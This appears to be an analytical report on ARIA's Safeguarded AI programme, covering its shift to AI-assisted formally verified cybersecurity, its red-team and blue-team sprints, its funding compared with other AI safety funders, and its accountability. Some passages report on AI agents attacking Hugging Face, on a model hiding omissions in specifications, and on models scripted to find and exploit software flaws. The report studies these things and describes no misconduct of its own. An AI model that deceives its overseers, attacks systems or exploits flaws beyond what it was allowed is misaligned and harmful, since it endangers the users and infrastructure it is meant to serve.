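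The effort required is the larger obstacle. The seL4 microkernel, one of the verified components in HACMS, has about 9,300 lines of code. ARIA estimates that verifying it took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably much more, because effort has tended to grow faster than system size. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), needed six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Researchers published the seL4 proof in 2009, three years before HACMS began, so HACMS itself accounts for only part of the work behind its result.

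ARIA is betting that AI has changed these costs. Some evidence comes from a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which general-purpose models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. But people had already written the specifications, and that is the part of the work AI helps with least.

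Ammann also cites work by the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean. It used a general-purpose AI model to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is impressive for a model without special training in proof. But the proof covers only files that the program itself compressed, and an attacker would send a malformed one. Ammann accepts that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system remains "genuinely hard".

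Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, and the cybersecurity call opened three months later. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* predicted that her background would raise questions about whether ARIA would become more defence-focused. ARIA said its mission would stay the same. The call concerns civilian infrastructure and requires teams to publish their proofs, both of which would be unusual for a military project.

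ARIA had decided to concentrate on tools before she arrived, and it hasn't described her as the source of the turn to cybersecurity. Her experience should help the agency judge the work, but it also means that ARIA's best precedent is its own chief executive's earlier programme, which staff may find harder to question than someone else's.

### The case for defence

Ammann's case for urgency starts with what AI models can already do for attackers. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. A short script prompted the model to read each file, look for something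 exploitable and check that the attack worked, with a little guidance from experts.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Ammann supports this but thinks attackers still have the advantage, because each repair fixes only one flaw and has to be installed on old systems that can't easily be taken offline. An example of this difficulty came on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days later the UK government announced it would invest in AI tools to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. ARIA is therefore funding a less common approach than finding and repairing flaws.

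ARIA's second thesis is that defenders would have the advantage if software were built differently. A network attack succeeds when the bits it sends push a program into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers specify every acceptable state and prove that no input can lead outside them, such attacks cannot succeed. ARIA limits this argument to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes phishing and other ways of deceiving people, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, and physical side channels (such as measuring a computer's power use to work out its secrets).

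Within those limits, the argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the specification and on the layers beneath the program. A compiler can introduce a fault absent from the source code, and a processor may behave differently from its manual. ARIA wants proofs to extend through the compiled program to the hardware, so that each step removes a place to attack. It admits that researchers often lack the formal descriptions they need, since the documents that define a processor's behaviour are hundreds of pages of ordinary prose.

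ARIA values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. It starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, and attributes 30% to 40% of such costs to pure cyber, which would be £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion. That figure assumes that every attack of this kind ends and no attacker switches to phishing. Many would switch, because a verified server still admits anyone who has stolen a valid password. The calculation shows that the problem is large but gives little idea of what a few verified components would be worth.

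### Blue teams, red team and sprints

The call opened on 20 May 2026 with £20 million, and the first deadline was 1 July. ARIA expected to fund three to six "blue teams", the security industry's term for defenders, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. A single red team, from an organisation that was not also a blue team, would attack everything they built under a service contract worth £2 million to £3 million.

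The blue teams have to produce software fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. One of ARIA's example targets is the part of an SSH server that handles data from attackers who have no account on it but can send it any bytes. Administrators use SSH to control most of the world's servers remotely. Another example is software that decides which devices may join a company's private network. It would have to guarantee that a device loses its access when the company revokes it, and that one compromised laptop cannot use outdated settings to reach others. ARIA also invited work on the systems that run AI models and on proof checkers themselves.

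Projects run in eight-week sprints. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, then a red team attacks it for one week. In the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. The red team can follow the work throughout, so it doesn't have to spend its attack week learning how the component works.

This schedule suits a field in which nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do six months later. If the models improve, a team can choose a harder target within two months, whereas the theory teams of 2024 had to plan around a language that nobody had defined yet. The schedule also gives the programme regular evidence from people whose job is to find fault, which it lacked before. The red team's reports should be clear enough to serve as a record for outsiders. ARIA has not promised to publish them, but it requires teams to publish all specifications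 and proofs.

The short cycle also has a drawback, because six weeks is very little time to verify something that matters, even with AI. A team that needs a year for a hard proof has to present it in parts. About seven sprints fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA estimates that a team will spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, or up to about £1.4 million over seven sprints, which is 40% to 56% of its award. The rest mostly pays for two to four people. A typical grant in responsive funding buys far more human time, and this mix of spending makes sense only if AI does most of the proving.

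ARIA lets the teams keep ownership of what they build. If a team hasn't tried to bring its system into use within a year of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the system openly. This condition is useful because verified software has often ended as a research prototype. ARIA says its "ultimate test of success" is whether operators of important systems adopt the components.

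### Who won, and how much money is left

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, more than it had expected. It later put their total value at £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's programme page describes them only as a group and does not name the teams or the red-teaming partner, so its readers cannot yet compare the winners with those of the earlier calls.

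The red team will have more work than ARIA planned, because ARIA expected it to handle three to five blue teams at a time and there are eight. Over seven sprints, that would mean 56 attacks. A budget of £2 million to £3 million would allow £36,000 to £54,000 for each, compared with £57,000 to £86,000 with five teams. AI can do some of the attacking, and ARIA may have raised the budget. If ARIA has not, the red team will test the blue teams' work less thoroughly than ARIA intended.

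Much of the cancelled machine-learning money also appears to have gone to cybersecurity. ARIA said in 2026 that it had moved the £18 million to the TA1 tools. But the parts of the original plan that it kept came to about £30 million, and the eight projects bring the total to £52 million. That leaves less than £7 million of the £59 million, and ARIA also has to pay the red team and any later winners from it. The £18 million cannot all have gone to TA1 unless the earlier projects cost far less than ARIA planned.

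ARIA kept the call open for further blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, gave 31 October as the next deadline and 30 November as the date for results. ARIA originally planned to review late applications about monthly but now reviews them quarterly. In December ARIA was still accepting proposals and had not set dates for the next round.

ARIA designed the projects to last 10 to 15 months and wants them to end by December 2027. A team that heard back at the end of November and took a month to sign its agreement would have 11 months. On the same schedule, a team from the following round would have about eight, so either those projects will be smaller or ARIA will have to extend the programme.

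### Did dangerous AI become openly available?

One reason ARIA gave for ending TA3's second phase was how companies release AI. TA3 had set out to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. Early in 2026 ARIA argued that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can help with harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

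The two best-known releases of the year do not fit this claim well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber risk. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary subscribers refuses advanced hacking requests. Both companies restricted access to dangerous capabilities despite an obvious commercial interest in selling their best models.

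ARIA made the claim before OpenAI released Astra, so it could not have considered that case, but it left the wording on its programme page until at least November. The reasoning was also weak at the time, because faster progress shows that dangerous abilities will exist sooner, but not that companies will make them available to everyone.

ARIA's claim holds up much better in a more modest form, that the industry had not moved towards certified products as the way to offer powerful AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which found the 22 flaws in Firefox, was on general sale. Restrictions are also temporary, since OpenAI said it planned to widen access to Astra and loosen its cyber safeguards, and one company's restraint lasts only until a less careful rival catches up. The companies' safeguards were lists of approved users and filters that block certain requests, which are a long way from the proofs of the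 2024 gatekeeper.

Which version is correct affects what ARIA should do next. If anyone can already use the most dangerous models, verified defences are late. If companies hold them back for some months, defenders have time to prepare, which Project Glasswing tried to use. Cybersecurity is a good priority in both cases, and more clearly so in the second. Neither case is a reason to stop funding a certified grid controller, because its value to the grid doesn't depend on who can use a hacking model. ARIA's better argument for dropping that work was that it had limited money and less than two years left.

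### Whether it is still the same bet

The programme's central technical idea, that an untrusted AI can search for proofs if a trusted program checks them, has not changed. Ammann has much better evidence than Dalrymple had in 2024 that AI can do the searching, so ARIA's early judgement on this point looks good.

The programme's claim about AI safety has changed a great deal since 2024, when its thesis was that proof could make powerful AI safe to use and that rivals would adopt the method once they saw it work. Success would have been enormously valuable, but it depended on many people's cooperation. The 2026 approach doesn't need that cooperation, so it is much more likely to produce some benefit. But it protects people from AI mainly by giving attackers fewer ways in. It does not address AI systems that persuade or deceive people, or that their owners misuse, and it offers no way to decide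 whether a particular AI system is safe to deploy.

The new plan also relies more on AI systems. ARIA's open questions include how far developers can keep frontier models aligned, and whether to assume the models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker cannot protect against a model that helps write the specification and leaves something out without disclosing it. In 2024, by contrast, the gatekeeper was supposed to matter most if AI systems turned out to be hard to steer.

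The two halves of the programme are also only loosely connected. TA1 is developing a language for systems that combine software with physics and chance, while the blue teams are mainly proving things about software, which they can already do with Dafny, Verus and Lean. ARIA doesn't require them to use the TA1 toolkit, and Ammann told applicants to use whatever AI and tools they could get. A blue team could therefore produce an excellent verified SSH server without using TA1's work. That would be a success for ARIA and for formal verification, but it wouldn't test the common language that has been part of the plan since 2024.

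ARIA's third test for a programme, that the capability is unlikely to come about without ARIA's help, is also harder to pass than it was. ARIA left verified software out of its 2024 applications call because it thought AI researchers there needed little more convincing, and it now cites growing investment in the field as a reason for confidence. The two positions are compatible if ARIA's aim is to go faster and further than others would, though that is less distinctive than its original aim. There is a good case for public money where the benefit is widely shared, as with a free SSH server from which no company would earn much.

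ARIA regards cybersecurity as a starting point and plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve. It has not decided whether to open another applications call in 2027. If a call opened in the spring and moved as quickly as the first, its teams would be at work by late summer, about four months before the programme ends.

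## The programme compared with open calls and other directed agencies

While ARIA was changing its plan, other funders were paying for AI safety research by inviting researchers to propose their own projects. The UK government ran one of these schemes, and ARIA was among its backers.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). ARIA had opened the competition for its £18 million award a month earlier. The fund pays for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control (limiting the harm a system can do if it doesn't). The other backers included UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million of computing credits. Ammann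 hoped for joint work on mathematical assurances that would complement Safeguarded AI.

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply to the AI Security Institute's call, whereas ARIA's later calls required most applicants to do most of their work in the UK. The institute's *How to apply* set out two stages. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which staff judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment, and each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

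The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. By then, new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project if all of it went to the 60 projects.

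The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Three that the institute singled out show how far apart they are:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their topics is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which no employer can do with a member of staff, so there may be ways of shaping its behaviour that have no human equivalent.
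- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Many different sets of weights can fit the same data, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will settle on. The new method should settle on solutions according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned ones.
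- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The gatekeeper uses an AI to search for proofs and a program to check them. LawZero's design divides the work similarly, but its two components communicate in ordinary language, so the checker can consider questions nobody has managed to formalise. However, this checker is itself a trained system, which people have more reason to doubt than a few hundred lines of code. LawZero hopes to reduce the danger by training it to have as little agency as possible.

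Bengio, Safeguarded AI's Scientific Director, was also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This is similar to the overlap between ARIA's theorists and the people who wrote the papers in its thesis. The field is small, and an open call draws on many of the same people as a directed programme.

But these three projects do not depend on one another. If the new optimiser fails, the economists can carry on, whereas the software teams in Safeguarded AI were waiting for a language that the theorists had not finished.

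### A philanthropic call with favourites

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned of a high bar for three others. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work outside the list but gave it lower priority.

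Open Philanthropy's call was broad, with 21 topics, but it discouraged three areas. One was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new research agendas, and Dalrymple's 2022 plan would have fitted that description well. Open Philanthropy had reason to be careful, since a long-shot agenda is hard to assess from a short proposal. But this made the call an awkward place to bring a plan like his. An advantage of ARIA's approach is that a programme director is free to fund one.

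The call also included an alternative to formal proof under the heading "Trust from first principles", where Open Philanthropy made the same comparison with nuclear power that ARIA had made. One of Open Philanthropy's preferred topics was estimating how often a model will do something very rare and very bad. If a chatbot gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in 10 million, testers who try 30,000 prompts have a 0.3% chance of seeing it. Researchers would instead use patterns in the network's internal activity to estimate the probability without having to observe the answer. Such an estimate can be wrong in ways that a proved limit cannot, but the method is meant for large language models, which even ARIA's defenders do not expect to verify directly.

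Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, chose 27 projects that February to share $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025).

### Three ways of paying for the same field

| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £59m over about three and a half years | £27m in one round | About $40m (£30m) |
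| Who set the agenda | The programme director, in a thesis | The institute listed priorities and applicants proposed projects | Staff and advisers listed 21 areas and applicants proposed projects |
| Number of approaches | One, with many methods inside it | 60 projects with no common design | 21 areas, with some room for others |
| Size of grant | About £159,000 on average for theory, £2.75m for cybersecurity and a planned £18m for machine learning | £50,000 to £1m | Usually $50,000 to $5m |
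| Time to award | Planned at three to five months from the opening of a call | Planned at 8 to 10 weeks from the deadline, but 23 weeks in practice | Reply to a 300-word outline in two weeks, then a decision about two months after the full proposal |
| Stopping or redirecting | The director can change projects, cancel later phases and move money between areas | Sponsors monitor progress and the institute pays monthly after milestone reports | Mainly when a project of six months to two years ends |

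ARIA has little advantage in speed. Open Philanthropy promised answers about as fast as ARIA's. The Alignment Project was slower than planned, perhaps because it had expected to sift the first-stage applications in a week and received more than 800.

The two open calls were also less open than the name suggests. Both funders published lists of what they wanted, and the Alignment Project's sponsors helped to reshape proposals before the decision. The funder's influence is strongest at that stage. Afterwards the institute can withhold payment from a project that misses its milestones, but the arrangement doesn't let it tell the Stanford physicists to work on something the economists need, as a programme director could at any point in a programme. Because the institute pays in arrears, a small team also has to cover its salaries first, though the institute could make an exception.

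By choosing a single plan, the director gives up the independence between projects that an open call offers. If 60 unrelated projects each had a 5% chance of an important result, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A programme that needed three parts to work, each with a 50% chance, would succeed 12.5% of the time. This comparison overstates the open call's advantage, because one good result out of 60 may be only a useful paper, while the programme would deliver a working system. The 60 projects are also not fully independent, since a change in how companies build AI could make many of them irrelevant together. Still, the comparison shows how much more a single plan has to deliver to justify its extra risk.

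Open calls can stop too. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. The 60 projects already funded kept their money, and nobody had spent a summer applying for the second round, whereas applicants for ARIA's machine-learning award had spent a summer on their applications.

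### A larger bet on one organisation

Philanthropists have also started making concentrated bets. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. The grant is worth about £120 million, twice the total budget of Safeguarded AI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money is for rigorous alignment research in which AI systems do much of the theoretical work alongside people. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

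Resolution's founders and Dalrymple drew nearly opposite lessons from AI progress. Dalrymple cancelled a dedicated team in November 2025 because he expected general models to acquire its skills anyway. The founders argue that a dedicated team has become worthwhile because models can now make real progress on theory. These judgements are partly compatible, because ARIA would have paid its organisation to fine-tune AI models, while Resolution plans no large training runs and will spend its computing budget on using models and on smaller experiments. Both would leave the training of powerful general models to the companies. They differ on whether a group of experts with a lot of computing power adds enough to be worth funding, and ARIA has since moved towards Resolution's answer by giving its cybersecurity teams large budgets to run AI models.

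Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. ARIA held back about half of Safeguarded AI's budget for second phases for a similar reason. The $160 million is a large sum for a single plan, but Resolution wrote that plan, not its funder. Writing the plan and concentrating the money are separate choices for a funder, and ARIA did both.

Coefficient Giving also gives its staff much of the discretion usually associated with agencies like ARIA. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants explains in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days.

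### How large a share of the field

A risky plan would be easier to justify if it received only a few per cent of the world's AI safety money, because the field could absorb its failure. If it received half, a mistake in the plan would set back the whole field.

Safeguarded AI's £59 million over three and a half years is about £17 million (roughly $22 million) a year. For the rest of the world, *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates funding from each of the main philanthropic funders. The estimates add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, most of it from Coefficient Giving. The table adds the AI Security Institute's £60 million a year (about $80 million), assuming the figure was the same in 2025.

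| Comparison | Total | Safeguarded AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, the AI Security Institute and Safeguarded AI, 2025 | About $660m a year | 3.4% |
| The same, 2026 | About $1.9bn a year | 1.2% |
| The AI Security Institute and Safeguarded AI | About £77m a year | 22% |
| Whole budgets of the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI | £86m | 69% |

The worldwide figures are rough. The philanthropic estimates are partly guesses and count some money twice when one funder gives through another. The digest lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field, but Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million, which would raise Safeguarded AI's share to 3.7%. The total leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies and most governments, so the true share is probably lower. However, much of the philanthropic money goes to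 policy and training, so Safeguarded AI's share of technical research alone would be larger, though still far below half.

The programme matters much more in Britain, where it accounts for about a fifth of what the two public bodies spend. That share will fall, because the government announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported. If the institute spent that over three years, the share would drop to about 14%. Much of the institute's budget pays its own staff to test AI models. Among the grants open to outside researchers, Safeguarded AI was more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Some of the Alignment Project's money came from companies, philanthropists and other governments, and some went to projects abroad. Any smaller grant schemes would reduce Safeguarded AI's 69% share, but most of the substantial public money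 open to British AI safety researchers in 2024 and 2025 was for formal guarantees.

Safeguarded AI also spends about twice as much a year as the United States gives its government centre for AI testing. The Indian Express put the centre's funding at about $10 million for 2026.

Philanthropic money from the largest funder rose from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. In 2024 it was easy to believe that some worthwhile ideas had no backer, but ARIA now has to explain more carefully why its idea would otherwise go unfunded. It can still point to verified public infrastructure, which is a less obvious cause for a donor worried mainly about misaligned superintelligence.

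### What research on ARPA-E adds

Funding shares do not show whether relying on one person's judgement is a good way to choose projects. The best quantitative evidence on this question comes from ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, which copied DARPA's model and began funding projects in 2009. Like ARIA, ARPA-E gives programme directors the final say after outside experts review the proposals.

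In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used ARPA-E's internal records to compare reviewers' scores with program directors' choices. They found that directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. If three reviewers gave one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 5 and 2, a panel ranking by average score would rate them equally, but an ARPA-E director would tend to choose the second. The directors' choices therefore produce a more uncertain set of projects than average scores would, as the agency intends.

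ARIA's wish for proposals that "spike" suggests a similar willingness to take risks. But the ARPA-E study measures how directors' discretion affects the choice of proposals within a programme, and it cannot show whether a director chose the right programme. The choice of programme matters more for Safeguarded AI, because all its early projects served one plan. A preference for disputed proposals is also less useful if everyone who applies already accepts the thesis.

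In *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney went on to study what happened after ARPA-E selected its projects. Staff kept changing projects' milestones, budgets and end dates, and ended some projects early. ARIA hopes for this kind of management, and ARPA-E's example makes the cancellation of the machine-learning award look less exceptional. But ARIA's decision was larger in scale, because it removed a whole technical area that other teams depended on, while an ARPA-E director who ends one weak battery project still has the others.

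Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney reviewed the ARPA model in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019). They identified its main elements as an unusually flexible organisation and directors with real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They argued that the model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology at the start of its "S-curve", in a field where the ordinary system of innovation works badly. An S-curve plots a technology's performance, which typically improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it reaches its limits.

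By this test, Safeguarded AI was a good candidate in 2024, when its field was new and had little other funding. Within 18 months, its parts were at different points on the curve. Proof-finding was improving quickly with commercial funding, while work on world models and specifications had barely started. On this reading, ARIA was right to withdraw from proof-finding, but the criteria would also have favoured keeping more money in modelling and specification than ARIA did when it turned to cybersecurity.

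The ARPA-E findings also transfer poorly because Safeguarded AI is harder to evaluate. An energy agency can use patents, prices and private investment to judge whether a project helped, and it runs dozens of programmes, so researchers can look for patterns across them. Safeguarded AI is a single programme, and its original aim was to prevent a catastrophe. HACMS, ARIA's favourite precedent, has a related weakness, because one success doesn't show how many DARPA programmes failed.

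It may eventually be possible to compare the two British schemes directly. Each Alignment Project team must submit a final report, which the institute will check against the agreed outcomes, and ARIA has begun to set benchmarks for individual projects. If both bodies published the results, outsiders could at least count how many projects in each scheme met their goals. It would still be hard to judge a director who often changes those goals for good reasons.

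## Public accountability for a director's bet

Dalrymple, Ammann and two ARIA executives abandoned the £18 million machine-learning award in 2025 without needing a minister's permission. No minister could have ordered them to continue, because the government can give ARIA directions only in the interests of national security. Auditors, MPs, peers and journalists can question such a decision only after ARIA has made it, and they do not all see the same evidence.

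### What the law leaves to ARIA

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to give "particular weight" to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. An auditor therefore can't treat a project as waste merely because it failed, and ARIA won't have broken any rule if the theorists in Safeguarded AI never finish their common language.

DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out the agency's relationship with the government, adds further freedoms. ARIA chooses its own programmes, and people with technical expertise decide which projects to fund. Public bodies normally need approval for "novel" or "contentious" spending, but ARIA's research funding doesn't count as such, even when the research itself is novel or contentious. ARIA also had to clear only one business case with the Treasury for its whole first multi-year budget,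 so it didn't need another for Safeguarded AI. This tolerance applies only to research, and ARIA is supposed to be as careful as any other public body about legal and operational risks.

Ministers have some indirect power. They appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, and can remove them on any grounds they consider appropriate. They can attach conditions to ARIA's funding and demand almost any information from it, even information it holds in confidence. But they can't dissolve the agency until 2032, and would then need the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A minister who disliked Safeguarded AI could replace the chair or argue for a smaller ARIA budget in future, but couldn't cancel the programme.

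The public has fewer rights to information from ARIA than from UKRI, because ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. If UKRI had run the competition for the machine-learning award, an applicant could ask how many others applied, and UKRI would have to answer or give a legal reason for refusing. With ARIA, she could ask its sponsoring department instead, but the department can release only what it already holds, and ARIA has no duty to supply the answer. According to a House of Lords briefing on the 2021 bill, MPs generally welcomed the new agency but questioned its accountability, and this exemption in particular.

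A 2025 legal challenge by Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, established that ARIA does have to answer requests for environmental information. In July 2025, the House of Lords heard that ARIA publishes its answers, along with quarterly disclosures about its funding. Little of Safeguarded AI concerns the environment, so the right to request this information is not much help in scrutinising the programme.

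ARIA is also exempt from the procurement rules that make most public bodies advertise large contracts and choose between bidders by a set procedure. Grants come under separate rules, and ARIA says it designed its standard agreements to comply with the Subsidy Control Act, which limits public support for businesses. In the cybersecurity work, the exemption matters most for the red team because it sells ARIA a service, though ARIA did advertise that role.

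### Audit and Parliament

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits ARIA's accounts every year. Ministers then lay the accounts before Parliament with a report on the agency's work, as they did with ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025). The audit checks whether ARIA recorded its spending correctly and had the authority to spend it, so a clean audit would not show that Safeguarded AI had succeeded as science.

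The Comptroller can also examine whether ARIA gets value for money, and can see documents held by the teams it funds. This may be the most thorough check on the programme, because an examiner could compare ARIA's public account of the cancelled award with its internal papers. The chief executive has to give evidence if the Commons Public Accounts Committee asks. Ilan Gur approved the cancellation, so Kathleen Fisher, the current chief executive, would have to defend a decision she didn't make.

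Select committees have no power over awards, but they can ask about anything. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Gur and Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, in November 2024. The Commons committee held its first session with ARIA on 3 September 2025 and asked the same two men 73 questions. The competition for the machine-learning award was open at the time, and ARIA abandoned it within about a month.

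### The awards to American companies

In May 2026 Democracy for Sale and the Guardian published a joint investigation into ARIA's funding of American firms. In *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers report that £52 million of the £400 million ARIA had allocated in two years went to nine firms based in the US and three with American headquarters that had set up UK arms shortly before their awards. A day after it incorporated a UK subsidiary, the venture capital firm Pillar VC received £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers. Rain Neuromorphics, whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, won nearly £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI. ARIA has since closed one of its two contracts with Rain, and it is unclear whether the company is still trading.

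The article describes six awards worth about £43 million in total, none of which belonged to Safeguarded AI. They paid for computing, a wearable brain device, fellowships, training in how to start a company, and networking events. The article doesn't identify the recipients of the other £9 million or mention Safeguarded AI, and ARIA chose the programme's cybersecurity teams after the article was published.

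Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said the Act required ARIA to benefit the UK and that it was unclear how funding American technology and venture capital firms did so. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to the UK, under contracts that protect the benefits. The £52 million is 13% of the total, which is compatible with ARIA's figure, particularly if ARIA counts new UK subsidiaries as UK-based.

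The legal duty is weaker than Onwurah suggested. ARIA must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK, and the Act expressly allows it to fund work abroad. It is therefore better to judge the awards on whether they were good value, which the timing of the new subsidiaries doesn't show. A firm that opens a British office just before signing may be doing the minimum to qualify, but Normal Computing, one of the three, told the journalists that a UK presence was a condition of its funding. Amin and Wichers understood that ARIA also charges a royalty when firms commercialise results outside the UK, but could not establish how this works.

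The journalists used public records of ARIA's funding. ARIA publishes the names of those it funds, so the ETC Group, an environmental campaign organisation, goes too far in accusing it of being determined to cast aside transparency. People can use the published names and sums to raise questions about the funding, but they usually need more information to answer them.

Peers returned to the subject on 8 September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that the former science minister Lord Drayson worried that ARIA's American partners would end up acquiring its best inventions. Fisher replied that the partners had to invest all the money in the UK, and that a new company's survival mattered more than where its investors came from.

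Safeguarded AI may also send money to the US that won't appear in a list of grant recipients. The eight cybersecurity projects could together spend up to about £11 million on computing. If the teams buy access to the leading AI models, much of that will probably go to American companies. This could still be the best use of the money, since ARIA's case for the work depends on what those models can do.

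### The chair's new job

Anthropic, whose models ARIA cites as evidence for its turn to cybersecurity, could be one of those suppliers. In 2026 it hired Clifford while he was still ARIA's chair. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister to Onwurah (McDonald, 2026). They decided in August that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and didn't use ARIA's information to help the company. The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, in a letter to the government, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he didn't want the job to distract from ARIA's work.

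McDonald agreed that Clifford could remain until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. ARIA was barred from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic in that time, though the ban would not clearly cover a funded team that bought access to Claude. Onwurah's letter does not allege that Clifford influenced any award, and he took the job long after ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning competition.

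In the same letter, Onwurah asked what the government had learned from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. She raised both AI safety and ARIA but did not mention the £59 million programme that connects them. This is understandable, since a conflict of interest is much easier to question than a change in the plan for a formal language. But it suggests that MPs are unlikely to notice if such a plan goes wrong quietly.

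### What an outsider can tell about Safeguarded AI

ARIA publishes more of its reasoning than the dispute over its secrecy might suggest. It published the game theory behind the programme, which few funders do, and included enough of Dalrymple's assumptions for readers to rework his results. It has published much less about its later decisions.

| Question | What ARIA has published | What an outsider would need to judge the answer |
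|---|---|---|
| Why this approach? | The 2024 thesis in successive versions, and the 2026 thesis | A comparison with other ways of spending £59 million on AI safety |
| Why these teams? | Six criteria, and lists of the theory and sociotechnical teams | The reasons for particular choices, and the names of the cybersecurity teams |
| Why cancel the machine-learning award? | An interview with Dalrymple | The number of applicants, and their forecasts of what they would add |
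| Where did the £18 million go? | A statement that it moved to the tools | Actual spending in each technical area |
| Is the work succeeding? | Papers, software and notes, mostly by the teams | ARIA's project evaluations, and an assessment by someone it doesn't fund |

ARIA has a duty to name its funding recipients, so the cybersecurity teams should appear in its disclosures, even though the programme page left them out.

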